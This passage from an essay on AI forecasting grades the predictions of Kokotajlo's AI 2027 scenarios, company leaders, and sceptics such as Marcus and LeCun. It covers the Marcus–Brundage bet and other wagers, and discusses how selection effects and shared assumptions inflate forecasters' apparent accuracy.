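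Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund named after the essay. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund had gained 47% in the first half of that year. Starting the fund shows that he was willing to act on his views, but its returns are poor evidence about the limits of reasoning models. Shares in companies that supply chips and power rise when others spend more on data centers, whether or not the spending makes AI much better. Half a year is also a short time to judge an investor, especially in a rising market.

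### Kokotajlo's scenarios

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. It anticipated chains of thought, large amounts of inference compute, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take Kokotajlo's story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, wasn't a neutral judge, because he was about to publish a sequel with Kokotajlo. But few other people wrote anything so detailed that early.

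The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, with superintelligence following within months. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and was not the median of the whole team.

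The authors have graded the scenario several times by estimating how fast the world is moving compared with their story.

| Graded in | Result |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the scenario's pace |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | AI's speedup of research is 5 months ahead of the scenario |

The grades depend partly on how the forecasters combine their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reached about 65% by averaging over categories. Giving each prediction equal weight would have raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%, but compute predictions would then have carried nearly half of the weight. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which gives the August grade, dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and compute predictions for late 2025. The rise between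 the two grades may therefore reflect the change in predictions as well as faster progress.

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result its authors accepted was 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) counted a score of 82% in late September as nearly on time. Revenue grew faster than the authors expected. They predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The authors call their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, since results from the survey they chose to measure it have hardly changed.

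The most interesting miss concerns the compute used to train each model. In the story, the leading company's newest model takes $10^{27}$ FLOP, and new data centers will soon allow $10^{28}$. But in February, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's models in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, under a hundredth of what the fictional company could soon use. The AI Futures Project still thinks overall compute grew mostly on schedule. Companies apparently used the compute for experiments, RL and running their models, and progress stayed fairly close to the story anyway.

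The November grade rests on METR's study of Anthropic. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

times the earlier level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that this surprised them. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. So their story was ahead of their model, and both came from the same people.

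The forecasters' dates have moved both later and earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding slipped to 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that it had moved to mid-2028 by April 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues said that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of that below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees that dates should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting to one report.

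### Short deadlines

Company leaders tend to be right about the direction of change but too early with the date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that this had not come true in any meaningful sense by that September, but by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google's production code. Todd advises reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

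Anthropic also said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a person does and works by itself for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a more testable statement and gave it about a 6% chance. Anthropic's forecast no longer looks absurd, but it will probably be wrong, since mathematics is only one discipline and Anthropic's own chart showed AI finishing none of its research tasks without human help. OpenAI predicted too little progress. It said in 2025 that it expected only "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026, but its agents then solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

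Elon Musk did worse. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. He argued partly from hardware. Gary Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, quotes him as saying that the amount of AI computing coming online was growing at least tenfold every nine months. That is about 21-fold a year, while Epoch AI's estimates give 2.5-fold for annual additions and 3.3-fold for the total. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars that he was wrong, and an investor offered to raise it to ten million, but Musk didn't answer. Marcus (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that in August 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of 2027.

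Optimists can also be right about a technology and wrong about its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped start the deep learning boom, said AI would make radiologists unnecessary within five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he gave two reasons why they still have jobs. Hospitals ordered more scans when scans became cheaper to read, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student who disliked people and only read scans.

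### The doubters

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticized large neural networks for longer than almost anyone. He argues that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's Law, and can stop holding at any time, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He was right about Musk's date. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would be able to do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marked that prediction correct. His complaint that models make things up has remained true for years, despite repeated promises of a fix.

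Marcus did badly at predicting how far AI would get despite those flaws. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year, Marcus called it "pure fantasy." Todd notes that Schmidt was one of the few people who got this right. In his defense, Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic software that follows explicit rules, and the mathematics results of 2026 relied on Lean to check the proofs, although the networks found the arguments.

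Yann LeCun's main claim, that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI, has no date, so nobody can score it yet. Some of his supporting arguments have done badly. In 2022 he said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could answer such questions. In 2023 he argued that models that write one token after another are doomed, because a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. A year later, o1 got more problems right by writing longer answers. His argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but RL training taught models to correct their mistakes.

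LeCun's view has better support than those examples. People learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, as Transformer points out. LeCun thinks that AI needs a model of the world that predicts what matters and ignores the rest, and that it must learn by acting. A robot using one of Meta's early systems of this kind moved objects it had never seen. If jobs outside software need that sort of learning, he could still be right about human-level AI even though he was wrong about chatbots.

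Ilya Sutskever said in 2025 that the age of scaling was over and that the field was going back to research, "just with big computers." He meant that new ideas would matter more than a further hundredfold increase in scale, though people often quote him as if he had predicted a stall. Most of the evidence since then supports his claim. Better methods and RL account for much of the progress of 2025 and 2026, including in Claude models that took fairly modest training runs. The rapid improvement in OpenAI's base models since February 2026 fits his view less well, unless it also came mainly from research. He also expected AI to need another 5 to 20 years to learn as well as a person, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

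### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus at the end of 2024 that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses if he loses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

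Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but can't use ten separate systems. None of the tasks requires a robot.

| Tasks | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel | *2025 in AI predictions* thought AI could perhaps pass the novel task by the end of 2025 |
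| Write obituaries and legal briefs without inventing anything | Marcus says that models still make things up |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert; learn almost any new video game within hours | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Far off, judging by current AI writing |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | Strong candidates in mathematics |
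| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Probably close |

The last two tasks have changed the most. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's model, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. They also wrote the proof in Lean. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting and it then went far ahead of him, so the judges would have to decide whether that counts as "little" human involvement. The proof task covers other people's papers, and Marcus and Brundage suggested a test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures allowed.

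Brundage's difficulty is that he needs eight. In *AI #196*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a heading from late November says that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. If both of the prize-winning writing tasks fail, AI has to manage all eight of the others. Even with a 90% chance on each, and assuming that they are independent, that would happen only

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

of the time. Successes probably go together, which would raise the figure. But several of the tasks demand near-perfect reliability, so Marcus could win the bet at a time when AI is solving problems that no human could. The judges haven't ruled, and Brundage has a year left.

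Two other wagers are about money instead of ability. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) records a bet made in May 2025, in which Remmelt staked 5,000 dollars against Abramovitch's 25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. To win, Remmelt needed two of three outcomes: OpenAI's annual revenue below 1.6 billion dollars, Anthropic's below 400 million, or a collapse in Nvidia's data center sales. Revenue at both AI companies is now far above those levels, so he has lost.

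The other bet began in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it wouldn't, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those stakes, MacAskill's side only has to think the chance is above 20% to expect a profit, so joining it doesn't require much confidence in explosive growth.

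### How much a good record proves

Whether the optimists appear to forecast well depends on how the predictions are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public claims, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. *2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates, and warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to have high expectations. The tournaments and surveys, in which everyone answered the same questions, found mostly underestimates. Someone could therefore find enough examples to argue that believers in scaling forecast well or badly.

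Forecasters who are famous for being right raise the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people each make three bold predictions, each with a one in five chance of coming true. If the predictions are independent, about eight people will get all three right by luck. If each person's three predictions all depend on whether one trend continues, about 200 will. Newspapers and investors then hear about those 200 but not the other 800.

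Most of the successful predictions in this field depended on AI continuing to improve quickly, which makes higher benchmark scores, longer time horizons, more revenue and bigger data centers all more likely. Suppose a person who understands AI would have given this trend an 80% chance of continuing, and a person who doesn't would have given it 40%. If the trend continues, the odds that a forecaster who predicted this understands AI double. Ten correct predictions that all follow from the trend also only double the odds, whereas counting them as ten separate successes would multiply the odds by 1,024.

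The forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra all commented on the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's prediction. The AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and Alexander, who graded Cotra, co-wrote *AI 2027*. In a comment, Thane (2025) suggested that *AI 2027* reflects the default view of a well-informed subculture, and asked whether the same had been true of the 2021 scenario. If it was, the group deserves some of the credit. That wouldn't make the forecasts worse, but agreement within the group is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

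Luck doesn't fully explain the accuracy of Gwern's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. They published early, in detail, and against the opinion of most researchers. Their critics had the same information but predicted less accurately how capable language models would become. This record is relevant when judging new claims of a limit on progress.

However, they were right mainly about the pace of progress. Gwern's 2020 essay was about pre-training on ever more text, Cotra's model attributed progress to more training compute and steadily better methods, and *AI 2027* predicted much larger training runs. Instead, RL and inference supplied a large part of the gains. Aschenbrenner, and Gwern in 2022, foresaw some of this, but neither could have known how much RL and inference would add.

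An optimist can argue that this makes the record more impressive, because when progress on one method slows, thousands of researchers look for another, and more compute helps them find and use it. Yudkowsky similarly expected AI before the 2050s because he thought people would either succeed with deep learning or discover something better. Chip makers kept Moore's Law going for decades by replacing one technique with another. But the argument for AI rests on essentially one large replacement so far, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

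A simple rule gives a rough idea of how far to trust a trend on the strength of its age alone. If we have no other information and are equally likely to be at any point in a trend's life, a trend that has lasted $t$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

of lasting another $s$ years. The rapid growth of training compute began around 2010, so it would have about an 80% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. The faster progress in capabilities began around 2024 and would have about a 40% chance. We do have other information, on chips, power and spending, and it should count for more than this rule. But the rule shows why a long record of growth in compute can't vouch for a much younger acceleration in what AI can do.

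The records therefore deserve real weight for forecasts a year or two ahead, provided that compute keeps growing and the measure is a benchmark or something equally easy to check. They deserve little weight for 2030 or for the economy as a whole, because people who agree on everything scored so far can still disagree completely about what follows. Matthew Barnett, a researcher, doubted that American growth would exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, but still expected *AI 2027* to look about right until then.

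Forecasters' records provide almost no evidence on whether compute can outweigh poor algorithms, because nobody has yet had to forecast AI progress during a long slowdown in compute growth. One of the few forecasts that such a slowdown would test is by Whitfill and colleagues, who predict that slower compute growth would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by seven years.
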